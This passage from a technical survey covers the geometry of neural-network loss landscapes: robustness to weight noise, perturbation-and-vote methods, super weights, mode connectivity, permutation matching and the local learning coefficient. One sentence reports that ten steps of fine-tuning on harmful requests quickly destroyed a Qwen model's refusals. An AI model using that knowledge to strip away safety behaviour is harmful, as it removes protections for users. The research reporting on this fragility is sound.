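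The trace of $H$ includes only its diagonal entries, so to second order, the average increase in loss from adding noise to every layer is the sum of the average increases from adding noise to each layer alone. Small random noise therefore cannot show how strongly layers interact unless one perturbs two layers together and examines the mixed terms for each draw of the noise.

How robust a network appears to weight noise depends on the metric. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token, so the answer stays the same until the noise is large enough to make another token the most likely. The loss can change sooner because it depends on the probabilities themselves. As the noise grows, the number of correct answers may therefore stay flat while the loss changes.

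### Basins around language models

Chen and colleagues counted correct answers, and they did see plateaus. They tested general knowledge, mathematics, coding and refusal of harmful requests. In Qwen2.5-7B the mathematics score stayed at 0.84 and the general-knowledge score at 0.76 for noise up to 0.0015 per weight. Coding fell away like this:

| Noise per weight | 0 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.006 |
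|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding score | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0 |

Here, "basin" means the flat region, a narrower sense than a region of low loss. Different random directions gave nearly identical curves, as expected if the curvature is spread across many directions. Larger models had wider basins. The 0.5-billion-weight model had hardly any flat region, and the 32-billion-weight model's basin was almost twice as wide as the 7-billion-weight model's.

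On a benchmark scored by likelihood, the same Qwen model's performance declined smoothly, with no flat region. Chen and colleagues argue that the basin is still more than a threshold effect, because inside it the noisy model often worded its solution differently and reached the same answer. This shows redundancy, since several routes lead to one answer, but scoring only the final answer also imposes a threshold.

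They also derive a guarantee. Let $p$ be the average score of the model under Gaussian noise of scale $\sigma$, and let $\Delta$ be any change to the weights. Then the average score of the changed model under the same noise is at least

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\|\Delta\|/\sigma\big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The result comes from work on randomised smoothing and holds for every direction, including the worst. The price is that it covers very little ground. With $p=0.9$ and $\sigma=0.003$, the guaranteed score drops to one half once $\|\Delta\|$ reaches 0.0038. The noise vector itself has a length of about 250 in a model with seven billion weights. Spread evenly over those weights, 0.0038 is a change of $5\times10^{-8}$ each, so the guarantee says next to nothing about ordinary fine-tuning. (The paper gives the noise at which safety stays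 above 0.9 as 0.003 in one place and 0.03 in another. The raw coding scores make the smaller figure easier to believe.)

Measurements along real fine-tuning directions are more useful than those along random ones. Chen and colleagues took the difference in weights between a fine-tuned and an original Qwen2.5-7B, rescaled it to the length of random noise, and moved the weights along it. The direction from Qwen's own long-context fine-tuning behaved much like a random one, while the direction from general instruction fine-tuning gave a narrower basin. The direction from ten steps of fine-tuning on harmful requests quickly destroyed the model's refusals but left mathematics, coding and general knowledge intact. A direction can therefore be close to the worst case for one behaviour and harmless for others, and a single loss averaged over all behaviours would hide this.

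### Whether longer pretraining makes models fragile

Chen and colleagues report that the basin widens as pretraining continues, and they suggest that further training might make a model more robust even when it barely improves the loss. However, *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* reports that models become more sensitive to weight changes, and the rising critical sharpness of OLMo-2 7B also suggests that longer training makes models less robust.

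These findings may be compatible, because a score can stay flat over a wider range of noise while the loss inside that range rises faster. If the weights grow during training, noise of a fixed size becomes smaller relative to them, which would widen the basin without any change in how the network uses its weights. The falling learning rate may also account for part of the rise in sharpness. Settling the question would require scoring one series of checkpoints both ways, with the noise scaled to the weights and the learning rate held constant.

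### Neural thickets

Noise can also improve a model's score. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, define the solution density as the probability that a random perturbation improves the score $s$ by at least a margin $m$:

$$\delta(m)=\Pr_{\epsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2I)}\big[s(\theta+\epsilon)\ge s(\theta)+m\big].$$

In tests with $\sigma=0.005$ on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights, the density of weight settings that do better on some task rose steadily with model size, for several values of $m$. The researchers call the surroundings of a large pretrained model a thicket because such settings are dense there.

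To test whether the improved models were better on every task, they scored 500 perturbations on seven tasks and computed one minus the average correlation between tasks. This measure also rose with model size. A perturbation that helped with mathematics might hurt chemistry, so they describe the perturbed models as specialists. If they are right, the average loss can be flat around the pretrained weights while the losses on individual tasks rise and fall steeply.

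Neither measure rules out the possibility that the perturbations only change which borderline questions a model gets right. Such perturbations would match or beat the original model about half the time, so $\delta(0)$ would be near one half for any model that tolerates the noise, and their scores would be uncorrelated between tasks. Larger margins are better evidence, provided that the test has enough questions to make a five-point gain unlikely by chance.

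Gan and Isola's method, RandOpt, draws up to 5,000 random perturbations of a trained model's weights, keeps the 50 that score best on a small set of questions, and answers new questions by a vote among the 50 resulting models. At equal training compute, it mostly matched or beat reinforcement learning, though RandOpt used 50 answers per question and the reinforcement-learned models used one. It failed on untrained networks and on a GPT-2 model with 0.1 billion weights. For a 3-billion-weight model tested on grade-school mathematics, 19.0% of all answers became correct only because their format was now acceptable, and 12.3% because the model now solved the problem.

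### The same gains without touching the weights

Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced the gains and then removed parts of the method. In OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, adding noise to all the weights, followed by selection and voting, raised accuracy from 66.6% to 90.8% on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle with a target number. Adding noise to any single layer recovered much of that gain, and adding it to just one component of the first layer recovered at least 85%.

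They then kept the weights fixed and instead added random numbers to the network's output scores (the logits). Each copy of the network has its own set of numbers, one for each token in the vocabulary. These numbers stay the same for all questions, so one copy might always slightly favour "so" over "therefore". Selection and voting work as before. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with 5,000 candidates for weight noise and 1,000 for logit noise.

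| Task | Original | Logit noise | Weight noise | Sampling and voting | Averaged weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 66.6 | 90.7 | 91.7 | 92.1 | 68.4 |
| GSM8K, word problems | 87.5 | 91.9 | 89.8 | 89.4 | 87.6 |
| MATH-500 | 63.3 | 81.3 | 80.7 | 77.7 | 62.0 |
| OlympiadBench | 38.0 | 52.5 | 48.3 | 49.8 | 36.5 |
| MBPP, short programs | 64.3 | 73.2 | 76.1 | 74.4 | 66.1 |
| ROCStories | 65.2 | 65.8 | 65.6 | 65.3 | 65.3 |
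| USPTO, chemical reactions | 28.6 | 42.7 | 42.6 | 36.3 | 31.9 |

With 5,000 candidates for each method and the original protocol, logit noise and weight noise were statistically indistinguishable on 22 of 28 combinations of model and task. Each was better on three of the other six. "Sampling and voting" uses fifty ordinary random samples from the unperturbed model, without selection, and accounts for most of the gain in this fairly strong model. Weaker models needed selection in addition to sampling and voting. The chemistry result is weak evidence because the selected models gained partly by guessing the most common reaction class more often.

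Averaging the fifty selected noise vectors would keep any useful direction they shared and cancel most of the rest. In the averaged-weights column, the model stays within about three points of the original on every task, so nearly all of the gain comes from the vote.

Dufour and colleagues explain the match between the two kinds of noise with a first-order expansion. Small weight noise $\sigma\epsilon$ shifts the logits by about $\sigma J(x)\epsilon$, where $J$ is the derivative of the logits with respect to the weights. At $\sigma=0.001$, the scale of their experiments, this linear estimate reproduced 89.7% of the changes in the top-ranked token. That fell to 47.2% at 0.004 and 25.3% at 0.006. Gan and Isola measured density at 0.005, on different models. The linear account therefore explains the voting results much better than it explains the density measurements, which nobody has fully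 explained yet.

The density measurements also seem hard to reconcile with the basin experiments. Chen and colleagues found that noise of 0.005 halved the coding score of Qwen2.5-7B, whereas Gan and Isola found many improved models in the same family at that noise level. However, the tasks differ, and a density counts the improved models without measuring how badly the others fail. Dufour and colleagues show that the voting gains are not evidence of useful structure around a pretrained model. They do not claim that such structure is absent, and their language experiments only go up to models with seven billion weights.

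### What one layer can tolerate

Random noise treats all changes of a given size alike. Aizpurua, Singh and Orús (2026), in *Weight Clustering Reveals the Importance of Relative Rank in Large Language Models*, tried to find out which properties of the weights matter by making large, structured changes. They sorted the entries of each weight matrix into 16 to 64 groups and replaced every entry with its group's average. This alone raised the perplexity of Llama 3.1-8B only from 8.64 to 9.08. They then kept the grouping and changed the 32 shared values of one MLP matrix in layer 10:

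| Change to the shared values | Llama 3.1-8B perplexity | SmolLM2-135M perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.08 | 27.52 |
| New random values, in the original order | 9.17 | 28.35 |
| New random values, in random order | 9.76 | 43.92 |
| Original values, shuffled | 20.67 | 3,151 |

Aizpurua and colleagues conclude that the relative order of the weights matters more than their exact values. But preserving the order isn't enough to maintain performance. One order-preserving change multiplied the variance of the weights by 55 and raised Llama's perplexity to 1,160. Rescaling the changed weights to their original mean and variance lowered perplexity to 9.09. Early layers tolerated less change than middle and late ones.

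The effect of order may partly reflect cosine similarity to the original matrix. Calculated from the distances and variances in the paper, this similarity is about 0.93 for the ordered replacement and about 0.1 for the unordered one. A layer that points in almost the same direction in parameter space as the original should behave almost the same, whatever the reason for the resemblance. However, Aizpurua and colleagues controlled for distance, mean and variance, and order still predicted the damage, most strongly in the 8-billion-weight model. The most surprising result may be that replacing one matrix with a nearly unrelated one of similar scale raised Llama's perplexity by only 7%, to 9.76, so the rest of the network can do without most of what that matrix contributes to ordinary text.

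### Which mistakes noise produces

Most of these experiments measure only the number of errors. *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients* (Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues, 2026) compares the kinds of errors made by a damaged model with those made by 88 people who had lost language abilities after a stroke. The model, LLaVA 1.6, names pictures using a language model with 40 layers and 13 billion weights. The researchers applied multiplicative noise to between 10% and 100% of the hidden units in one layer at a time, and collected about 37 million naming attempts on a standard clinical test.

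The noise had a standard deviation of 1.1 to 2.0 times each weight's magnitude, enough to reverse the sign of 18% to 31% of the affected weights. Even so, the mildest settings lowered the share of correct names by only five to ten percentage points.

For each of 175 pictures, Yang and colleagues compared how often the patients and the model gave each kind of response. These rates correlated for six of the eight kinds, with coefficients from 0.32 to 0.50. The six included correct answers and errors of meaning, such as "dog" for a cat. The correlation was only 0.11 for errors that sound like the target ("mat" for "cat") and 0.08 for invented words unrelated to it. Yang and colleagues had predicted this difference because the model has no stage that assembles speech sounds. The model matched the patients most closely when the noise was in layer 22.

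The correlations for errors of meaning are evidence that damage exposes competition between related words in both the model and people, but they don't establish that the two share a mechanism. An ambiguous picture or a rare word could make an item hard for any system that learned names from human language. Comparing the layers' effects on pictures matched for difficulty would be a stricter test.

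### Single weights that matter

In rare cases, one weight matters more than millions of others. *Unveiling A Core Linguistic Region in Large Language Models* (2023) describes an early example in LLaMA-2-13B. The weight is in a normalisation step and multiplies one coordinate of the residual stream at every position in the text. Resetting the weight to its initial value raised perplexity from 5.9 to 83,224, and multiplying the weight by ten raised it to 4,363. Changing the weight for the same coordinate one layer earlier did not affect the output.

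Later work found such "super weights" in the second matrix of MLP layers, where they produce extreme activations. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, set previously published super weights to zero in five models. Perplexity rose by orders of magnitude in all of them, from 9.59 to 42,024 in OLMo-7B. Accuracy on multiple-choice science questions fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%, so here too the measured damage depends on the score used. In five other models, they removed the largest weights instead, with no measurable effect. Size alone does not identify a super weight, and it remains unclear whether those five models have any.

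In OLMo-1B, nine weights produced the largest activation spikes in all 1,000 text samples tested. The model has 1.28 billion weights, so deleting a million at random would remove one of the nine less than 1% of the time. Small Gaussian noise would change all nine, but each by only a fraction of its size, so neither kind of random test is likely to reveal them.

A weight can be essential to a network without being a good one to train. When Subramanian and colleagues fine-tuned only the 100 to 8,192 highest-ranked weights of the OLMo models, accuracy fell to about 25%, no better than guessing. Training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same layers of OLMo-1B raised accuracy from 60.7% to 64.2%.

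## Low-loss paths between separately trained networks

Training the same architecture twice from different random initial weights often produces two networks with nearly equal loss but very different weights. Researchers measure the loss along paths between them in weight space to learn whether both networks lie in the same low-loss region.

The simplest path is a straight line. For trained weights $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$, the loss barrier is

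$$B=\max_{0\le\alpha\le1}\Big[L\big((1-\alpha)\theta_A+\alpha\theta_B\big)-(1-\alpha)L(\theta_A)-\alpha L(\theta_B)\Big].$$

The subtracted terms are what the loss would be if it changed at a constant rate from one network to the other. Two networks are linearly connected if the barrier is zero, up to measurement noise. If the barrier is positive, the loss is not convex along the line between them, but a zero barrier does not guarantee that the loss is convex in the region around that line.

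The two-weight loss $\tfrac12(w_1w_2-1)^2$ has minima at $(1,1)$ and $(10,0.1)$. Halfway along the straight line between them, $w_1w_2$ is 3.025, which gives a loss barrier of 2.05, but the curve $w_1w_2=1$ joins the same two points at zero loss.

### Training a curved path

Two groups showed in 2018 that curved low-loss paths also exist between real networks. Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, used a Bezier curve with one adjustable point $\phi$:

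$$\theta(r)=(1-r)^2\theta_A+2r(1-r)\,\phi+r^2\theta_B,\qquad 0\le r\le1.$$

The ends stay fixed, and training adjusts $\phi$ to minimise the average loss along the curve. Each step draws a random $r$, computes the gradient of the loss at $\theta(r)$ and multiplies it by $2r(1-r)$ to get the gradient for $\phi$. In the two-weight example, $\phi=(0.82,0.08)$ keeps the loss at or below about 0.01 along the whole curve. For a 164-layer image classifier trained on CIFAR-100, the loss was nearly constant along the curve but high on the straight line between the ends. A path made of two straight segments also worked.

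Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018), in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, adapted a method from chemistry called AutoNEB. It places a series of weight settings, called pivots, between the two networks, links neighbouring pivots with artificial springs and moves each pivot towards lower loss. If the springs are too stiff, they pull the path straight. *Essentially No Energy Barrier Between Independent Fermionic Neural Quantum State Minima* (2026), which applies the method to networks that represent quantum states, explains that AutoNEB prevents this by making the springs act only along the path. The loss gradient moves pivots only at right angles to the path, so they cannot slide along it away from high-loss regions. AutoNEB adds pivots wherever the loss between two neighbours is still too high.

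### Networks that share early training

In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) found straight low-loss paths between larger networks that shared the start of training. They trained one network for a while, copied it, and finished training each copy with the data in a different order. The copies ended up linearly connected if they split after a certain point, which came early in training. Neyshabur and colleagues (2020) found that networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained model are usually linearly connected too.

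Closeness alone does not explain why the copies are connected. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Yunis, 2026) found that the distance between finished copies was of the same order as the distance each had travelled since the split. Yunis also trained many copies from one split and took random weighted averages of all of them. When the split came late enough, these averages nearly always had a lower loss than the nearest copy, while random noise around a copy almost always raised the loss. For one small image classifier, more than 300 copies spread out in as many dimensions as their number allowed.

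### Reordering the hidden units

Networks trained from different starting weights usually have a barrier on the straight line. Part of the reason may be that their hidden units are in a different order. Take a network with one input and two hidden ReLU units, with incoming weights 1 and $-1$ and outgoing weights of 1:

$$f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)=|x|.$$

Swapping the units changes the incoming weights to $-1$ and 1 but leaves the function the same. Averaging the two networks' weights makes both incoming weights zero, so the resulting network outputs zero for every $x$. Swapping the second network's units back before averaging gives $|x|$ again.

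Entezari and colleagues conjectured in 2021 that, with the right reordering, independently trained networks lie in a single basin. Checking every order is impossible, since a layer of 512 units has more than $10^{1000}$ of them. In *Git Re-Basin* (2022), Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa therefore look for the order that brings the weights closest together. Their weight-matching algorithm tries to minimise

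$$\sum_l\big\|W_A^{(l)}-P_lW_B^{(l)}P_{l-1}^\top\big\|_F^2,$$

where $P_l$ is the permutation matrix for layer $l$. The factor $P_{l-1}^\top$ is there because reordering one layer's units also reorders the next layer's inputs. The algorithm solves for one layer at a time while holding the others fixed, and it needs seconds of computing and no training data. In the two-unit example, the sum is 8 before the swap and 0 after it. A variant called activation matching compares the units' outputs on real inputs instead.

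Ainsworth and colleagues say that weight matching completely removed the barriers between some independently trained image classifiers. *Mode Combinability* (2023) points out that those networks all used layer normalisation and were 16 or 32 times wider than usual. Jordan and colleagues later extended the result to other kinds of normalisation, but Yunis notes that it still fails for networks of standard width.

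If reordering neurons could place all the networks in a single basin, then reordering networks A and B to match a third network C should also make A and B linearly connected to each other. Sharma, Kwok and colleagues (2024), in *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation*, argue that earlier work had tested only pairs. They found that matching two networks to a third lowered the barrier between them, especially in wider networks. They conjecture that the barrier would vanish in sufficiently wide networks.

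### How small a change sends a run elsewhere

Frankle's copies saw different data orders throughout their separate training, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of a difference at one moment. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) gave both copies the same data order and arithmetic, and changed one copy's weights once. Without that change, the finished copies were identical. The researchers measured the size of each change relative to the weights at initialisation, and computed the barrier at the end of training from 11 evenly spaced points between the two copies.

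For a ResNet-20 classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a change of 0.01% at the start of training was enough to produce a large loss barrier, and so was a change to a single weight. The single-weight change was smaller than the random differences that hardware introduces, so two ordinary runs with the same random seed can end in different basins.

This sensitivity faded quickly. After 0.5% of training, or about 125 of 25,000 steps, the same changes produced much smaller barriers. After half of training, only changes of about 10% produced any barrier. At initialisation, Gaussian noise and the gradient of a random batch both led to high barriers. Later, the network was more robust to Gaussian noise, as one would expect if most random directions are flat.

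Weight matching did not reduce these barriers. Kwok and colleagues conclude that the copies probably learned different functions rather than the same function with its units reordered. The algorithm might have missed a better order, but they also compared the copies' internal activations using a measure that ignores unit order, and found larger differences when the barrier was higher.

A longer learning-rate warm-up and a wider, shallower network each made training more stable, but even together they did not remove the barriers caused by changes at initialisation. The effect of batch size is unclear, because the paper's main text reports that larger batches improve stability but its appendix reports the opposite.

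Pretrained image classifiers were far more stable. When Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned a fully pretrained ResNet-50 from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10, changes of up to 1% produced no measurable barrier. Language models did not always become more stable with more pretraining. The researchers fine-tuned checkpoints of a BERT model from 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million pretraining steps, and the last checkpoint gave the largest barriers on two of the five tasks. On one of those two, which asks whether a sentence answers a question, it also reached the highest accuracy, 91%, so greater sensitivity did not necessarily mean worse results. OLMo-1B, fine-tuned on math word problems, also became less stable with longer pretraining.

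### What linearly connected networks share

Yunis looked for weights shared by connected networks. Any weight matrix can be written as $W=\sum_j\sigma_ju_jv_j^\top$, where each term maps one input pattern $v_j$ to one output pattern $u_j$ with strength $\sigma_j$. He measured the overlap $|\langle u_jv_j^\top,u_j'v_j'^\top\rangle|$ between terms of the same rank in two copies of a network. He did this for an image classifier, an image generator, a speech recogniser and a language model.

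In all four, linearly connected copies shared a small number of their strongest terms and almost none of the rest. Networks with different starting weights did not share these terms and were not connected by a low-loss line, even when they were trained on the data in the same order after the split. When Yunis added increasingly strong noise early in training, the overlap and the linear connection disappeared together.

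His explanation is that averaging keeps a shared term at full strength but halves a term that only one network has. Deleting the weaker half of the terms in every matrix except those in the final layer barely changed performance, so losing weak terms matters little.

Yunis regards the strongest terms as the features a network has learned, so on his account connected networks share their main features. The noise experiment doesn't show that sharing these terms causes the connection, since noise strong enough to change them changes much else in the run. Reordering the units in a layer also shuffles the entries of $u_j$, so two networks that compute the same function can have little overlap. Yunis cites Ito and colleagues (2024), who found that permutation matching aligns the strongest singular vectors, which fits his explanation.

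### Why training stays in one basin

If low-loss paths lead away from a solution, noisy training might be expected to wander along them, but it rarely does. Di Carlo and colleagues attribute this to curvature that rises along the path. They illustrate the idea with a valley whose loss is $\tfrac12g(y)x^2$. The floor, $x=0$, has zero loss everywhere, but the walls are steeper where $g(y)$ is larger. Noise makes $x$ jitter with variance $T/g(y)$, where the effective temperature $T$ is roughly proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. The average force along the valley is then

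$$-\tfrac12\,g'(y)\,\langle x^2\rangle=-\frac T2\,\frac{d}{dy}\ln g(y).$$

(The paper's version omits the factor of one half.) The force pushes towards wider parts of the valley even though the floor is level. It has the same form as the force that lowers sharpness at the edge of stability, but noise, rather than instability, moves the weights back and forth. Physicists call it entropic because it comes from noise.

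In this model, the long-run probability of being at $y$ is proportional to $g(y)^{-1/2}$. With many steep directions these factors multiply, so a modest rise in curvature can act as a strong barrier. If the curvature in 100 directions were 10% higher in the middle of a path than at its ends, the middle would be about 117 times less likely than the ends.

Di Carlo and colleagues built AutoNEB paths between separately trained image classifiers. The loss dropped just inside each end and then stayed roughly constant, while the sharpness and the trace of the Hessian kept rising towards the interior. To measure the force, they trained networks starting from points inside a path and, after every 15 steps of SGD, moved the weights back to the nearest point on the path. The networks drifted to the nearer end even where this slightly raised the loss. They drifted faster with smaller batches and larger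 learning rates, as the model predicts.

Without the correction back to the path, the weights moved away from it in other directions. The experiment therefore shows a force along the path, but not that ordinary training would return to the same endpoint. AutoNEB also finds only some of the many possible paths, and the others may have different curvature. Curvature rose similarly along straight paths between copies with shared early training, which makes it less likely that AutoNEB produced the effect.

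On those straight paths, the loss varied more than the curvature when the copies split early, and the curvature varied more when they split late. Di Carlo and colleagues conclude that entropic barriers matter more late in training. However, they compare loss and curvature by the ratio of the highest to the lowest value along each path, and doubling the loss need not hinder training as much as doubling the curvature. They also suggest that entropic barriers may keep training away from solutions that overfit, but they have not tested this.

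### Whether connected networks work alike

A curved low-loss path between two networks is almost no evidence that they use the same mechanism. An argument that Yunis credits to Kuditipudi and colleagues (2019) shows why. Suppose a network with one hidden layer uses only half its units, and the other half have outgoing weights of zero. Giving these idle units the incoming weights of an unrelated network doesn't change the output. One can then gradually move the first half's outgoing weights to zero while moving the second half's, at the same rate, to their values in the unrelated network. At every point, the output scores are a weighted average of the two networks' scores. Cross-entropy is convex in the scores, so the loss never exceeds that of the worse network, however different their mechanisms are.

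A straight low-loss path is more informative, but the networks at its ends can still behave differently. Yunis counted the training examples that every copy in a connected group classified correctly and found far fewer than the copies' average accuracy would suggest. Some of that gap is unavoidable, because ten networks with 90% accuracy and independent errors would all be right on only 35% of examples. Agreement between pairs would be a better measure. Kwok and colleagues found that networks with no barrier between them still differed in their internal activations.

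Some researchers have argued in the other direction, that a barrier implies a difference in mechanism. *Proving Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks via Optimal Transport* (2023) describes earlier work as proving that networks without a linear connection are mechanistically dissimilar. Unless the claim allows for reordering neurons, the two networks that compute $|x|$ are a counterexample, since they work identically but have a barrier between them. For large networks, no practical algorithm is sure to find the best order, so a barrier that remains after weight matching doesn't prove that the networks work differently. Behavioural evidence comes from Juneja and colleagues (2022), who found that training noise alone could send fine-tuned language models into different basins, and that models in the same basin tended to generalise in similar ways.

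## The tempered posterior and the local learning coefficient

The local learning coefficient (LLC) describes how much low-loss space surrounds a trained network, taking all directions into account at once. The loss along a path between two networks doesn't show how wide the low-loss region is, because the path is only a single line through it. Researchers estimate the LLC by moving the weights at random near their trained values, with a bias towards low loss, and recording the average rise in loss.

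### A distribution over weights

The tempered posterior has a density proportional to $e^{-n\beta L_n(\theta)}\pi(\theta)$, where $\pi(\theta)$ is the prior. The factor $e^{-nL_n(\theta)}$ is the likelihood of the $n$ examples given the weights, and tempering raises it to the power $\beta$, which is 1 in the ordinary posterior. When $\beta$ is small (a high temperature), weights with a higher loss are still fairly likely. The product $t=n\beta$ determines how widely the weights spread. With a flat prior, their standard deviation along a direction of curvature 1 is $1/\sqrt t$, which is 0.1 at $t=100$ and 0.01 at $t=10{,}000$.

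The full posterior covers every good network, including all the reordered copies of the trained one. To study a single network, Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, replace the prior with a Gaussian centred on the trained weights $\theta^*$:

$$p(\theta)\propto\exp\!\Big(-n\beta L_n(\theta)-\frac\gamma2\|\theta-\theta^*\|^2\Big).$$

A larger $\gamma$ keeps the samples closer. They set $\beta=1/\log n$, using the natural logarithm. With a million examples, $\beta$ is about 0.072 and $t$ is about 72,000.

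People also temper posteriors to get better predictions. They average the predictions of many sampled networks and choose the temperature that works best on new data. Wenzel and colleagues reported in 2020 that deep networks predicted better with $\beta$ above 1, a setting known as a cold posterior. LLC estimation uses a $\beta$ far below 1 and makes no predictions with the sampled networks. The temperature only determines how far from the trained weights the measurement extends. The Gaussian is centred on weights that training has already found from the data, so it isn't a prior belief about the weights.

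### How fast the low-loss region shrinks

Let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of the weight settings in a small ball around $\theta^*$ whose loss is less than $\epsilon$ above the loss at $\theta^*$, where $\theta^*$ is a minimum of the population loss. Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory gives its form as $\epsilon$ goes to zero:

$$V(\epsilon)\approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}\Big(\log\frac1\epsilon\Big)^{m-1}.$$

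The exponent $\lambda$ is the LLC, the multiplicity $m$ is a positive integer, and $c$ is a constant. When $m=1$, halving the tolerance divides the volume by $2^\lambda$, so $\lambda$ is the number of extra bits needed to specify the low-loss region each time the tolerance halves. The theory assumes that the loss equals its Taylor series near every point, which is not true everywhere for ReLU networks.

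These four losses show how the exponent compares with a count of the Hessian's nonzero eigenvalues at the origin:

| Loss | Low-loss region | LLC | Half the number of nonzero eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u^2+v^2$ | disc of area $\pi\epsilon$ | 1 | 1 |
| $(u+v)^2$ | strip with area proportional to $\epsilon^{1/2}$ | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| $w^4$ | interval of length $2\epsilon^{1/4}$ | 1/4 | 0 |
| $u^2v^2$ | cross of area $4\epsilon^{1/2}+2\epsilon^{1/2}\log(1/\epsilon)$ | 1/2, with $m=2$ | 0 |

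The area in the last row follows from a short integral. Inside the square where $u$ and $v$ lie between $-1$ and 1, the low-loss points satisfy $|uv|<\sqrt\epsilon$. In one quadrant, $v$ can take any value up to 1 while $u$ is below $\sqrt\epsilon$, and any value up to $\sqrt\epsilon/u$ after that. The area of the quadrant's share is

$$\sqrt\epsilon+\int_{\sqrt\epsilon}^{1}\frac{\sqrt\epsilon}{u}\,du=\sqrt\epsilon\,\Big(1+\tfrac12\log\frac1\epsilon\Big),$$

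and there are four quadrants. The logarithm makes the exponent hard to measure. Lowering the tolerance from $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-6}$ shrinks the area by a factor of 7.1 instead of 10, which looks like an exponent of 0.43.

For more complicated losses, the exact method is a change of coordinates called a resolution of singularities. Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964 that one always exists, but nobody can do the calculation for a realistic network. In the new coordinates, the loss is a product of even powers of the coordinates, multiplied by a smooth positive factor. A coordinate $s$ that appears in the loss as $s^{2k}$ and in the volume element as $s^h$ contributes the fraction $(h+1)/(2k)$. The LLC is the smallest of these fractions, and $m$ is the number of coordinates whose fraction equals this minimum. For $u^2+v^2$, substituting $u=s$ and $v=sz$ gives $s^2(1+z^2)$ with volume element $|s|\,ds\,dz$,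 so $k=h=1$ and the LLC is 1. For $u^2v^2$, both coordinates contribute 1/2, so the LLC is 1/2 and $m=2$.

The LLC avoids the rescaling objection to sharpness. A smooth, invertible change of coordinates stretches volumes near a point by a factor that stays between two positive limits, so it can change $c$ but not $\lambda$. The loss $\tfrac12(w_1w_2-1)^2$ has an LLC of 1/2 at both $(1,1)$ and $(10,0.1)$, although it is much sharper at the second point.

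A low LLC doesn't mean that the function is simple in an absolute sense. Lau and colleagues give the example of a model with one weight $w$ between 0 and 1, which computes

$$f_w(x)=w^8f_1(x)+(1-w^8)f_2(x),$$

where $f_1$ is the identity and $f_2$ is a random lookup table. If the identity is the correct answer, the loss near $w=1$ rises as $(w-1)^2$ and the LLC is 1/2. If the table is correct, the loss near $w=0$ rises as $w^{16}$ and the LLC is 1/16. The LLC measures how precisely this particular model has to set its weights. Lau and colleagues accept Joar Skalse's objection that it would therefore be circular to explain why networks favour simple functions by saying that they favour a low LLC. They suspect that in real networks the two kinds of simplicity go together, because the weights act more like a program than like a dial between two given functions, but they have no proof.

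### From volume to average loss

Measuring a volume in a billion dimensions is hard, but measuring an average loss is easy. Write $K(\theta)=L(\theta)-L(\theta^*)$ for the excess loss and $\langle K\rangle$ for its average under the tempered posterior. Watanabe's theorem, in the form that Elliott and Murfet give, is

$$t\,\langle K\rangle=\lambda+O\!\Big(\frac1{\log t}\Big).$$

When $m=1$, the leading term follows from the volume law. If $V(K)=cK^\lambda$, the volume of weights with an excess loss between $K$ and $K+dK$ is proportional to $K^{\lambda-1}dK$, and the posterior multiplies this by $e^{-tK}$. So

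$$\langle K\rangle=\frac{\int_0^\infty K^{\lambda}e^{-tK}dK}{\int_0^\infty K^{\lambda-1}e^{-tK}dK}=\frac{\lambda}{t}.$$

In the regular case, all $d$ eigenvalues of the Hessian are positive. The variance along eigenvector $i$ is $1/(t\mu_i)$, so that direction adds $\tfrac12\mu_i\times1/(t\mu_i)=1/(2t)$ to the average loss. The eigenvalue cancels because the weights move less along steep directions, by exactly enough that every direction adds the same amount. The total is $d/(2t)$, and the LLC is $d/2$ whatever the eigenvalues are. In physics, the energy of a set of vibrating springs also divides equally among them, and $\lambda$ corresponds to the heat capacity at low temperature.

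A logarithm in the volume law makes the theorem's limit very slow to arrive. For $u^2v^2$, the same integrals give

$$t\langle K\rangle\approx\frac12\cdot\frac{\log t-0.04}{\log t+1.96}.$$

At $t=72{,}000$ this is 0.42, and it comes within 1% of the true 0.5 only once $t$ reaches about $10^{86}$. So even a perfect sampler would give too low a value here.

The theorem concerns the population loss, but experiments use the empirical loss $L_n$, which is the reason for a small $\beta$. Take a regular model that can represent the true distribution, and let $\theta^*$ be the best weights for the population. The minimum of $L_n$ lies below $L_n(\theta^*)$ by $d/(2n)$ on average, because some other weights always fit the sample slightly better. The posterior average of $L_n$ lies above that minimum by $d/(2n\beta)$. Subtracting and multiplying by $n\beta$ gives an average of

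$$n\beta\big(\langle L_n\rangle-L_n(\theta^*)\big)=(1-\beta)\,\frac d2.$$

At $\beta=1$ this is zero however many weights the model has. The theorem requires a large $n\beta$ and this correction requires a small $\beta$, and $\beta=1/\log n$ satisfies both. With a million examples, the remaining shortfall is 7%. Watanabe chose $\beta=1/\log n$ because it also makes the average of $nL_n$ match, to leading order, the free energy that Bayesian statisticians use to compare models.

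### A soft count of constrained directions

The Gaussian around the trained weights changes the answer when $t$ is finite. Let $r=1/\sqrt\gamma$ be the distance over which the Gaussian alone would let each weight spread. For a quadratic loss, the variance along eigenvector $i$ is then

$$\frac{1}{t\mu_i+1/r^2}=\frac{r^2}{1+tr^2\mu_i}.$$

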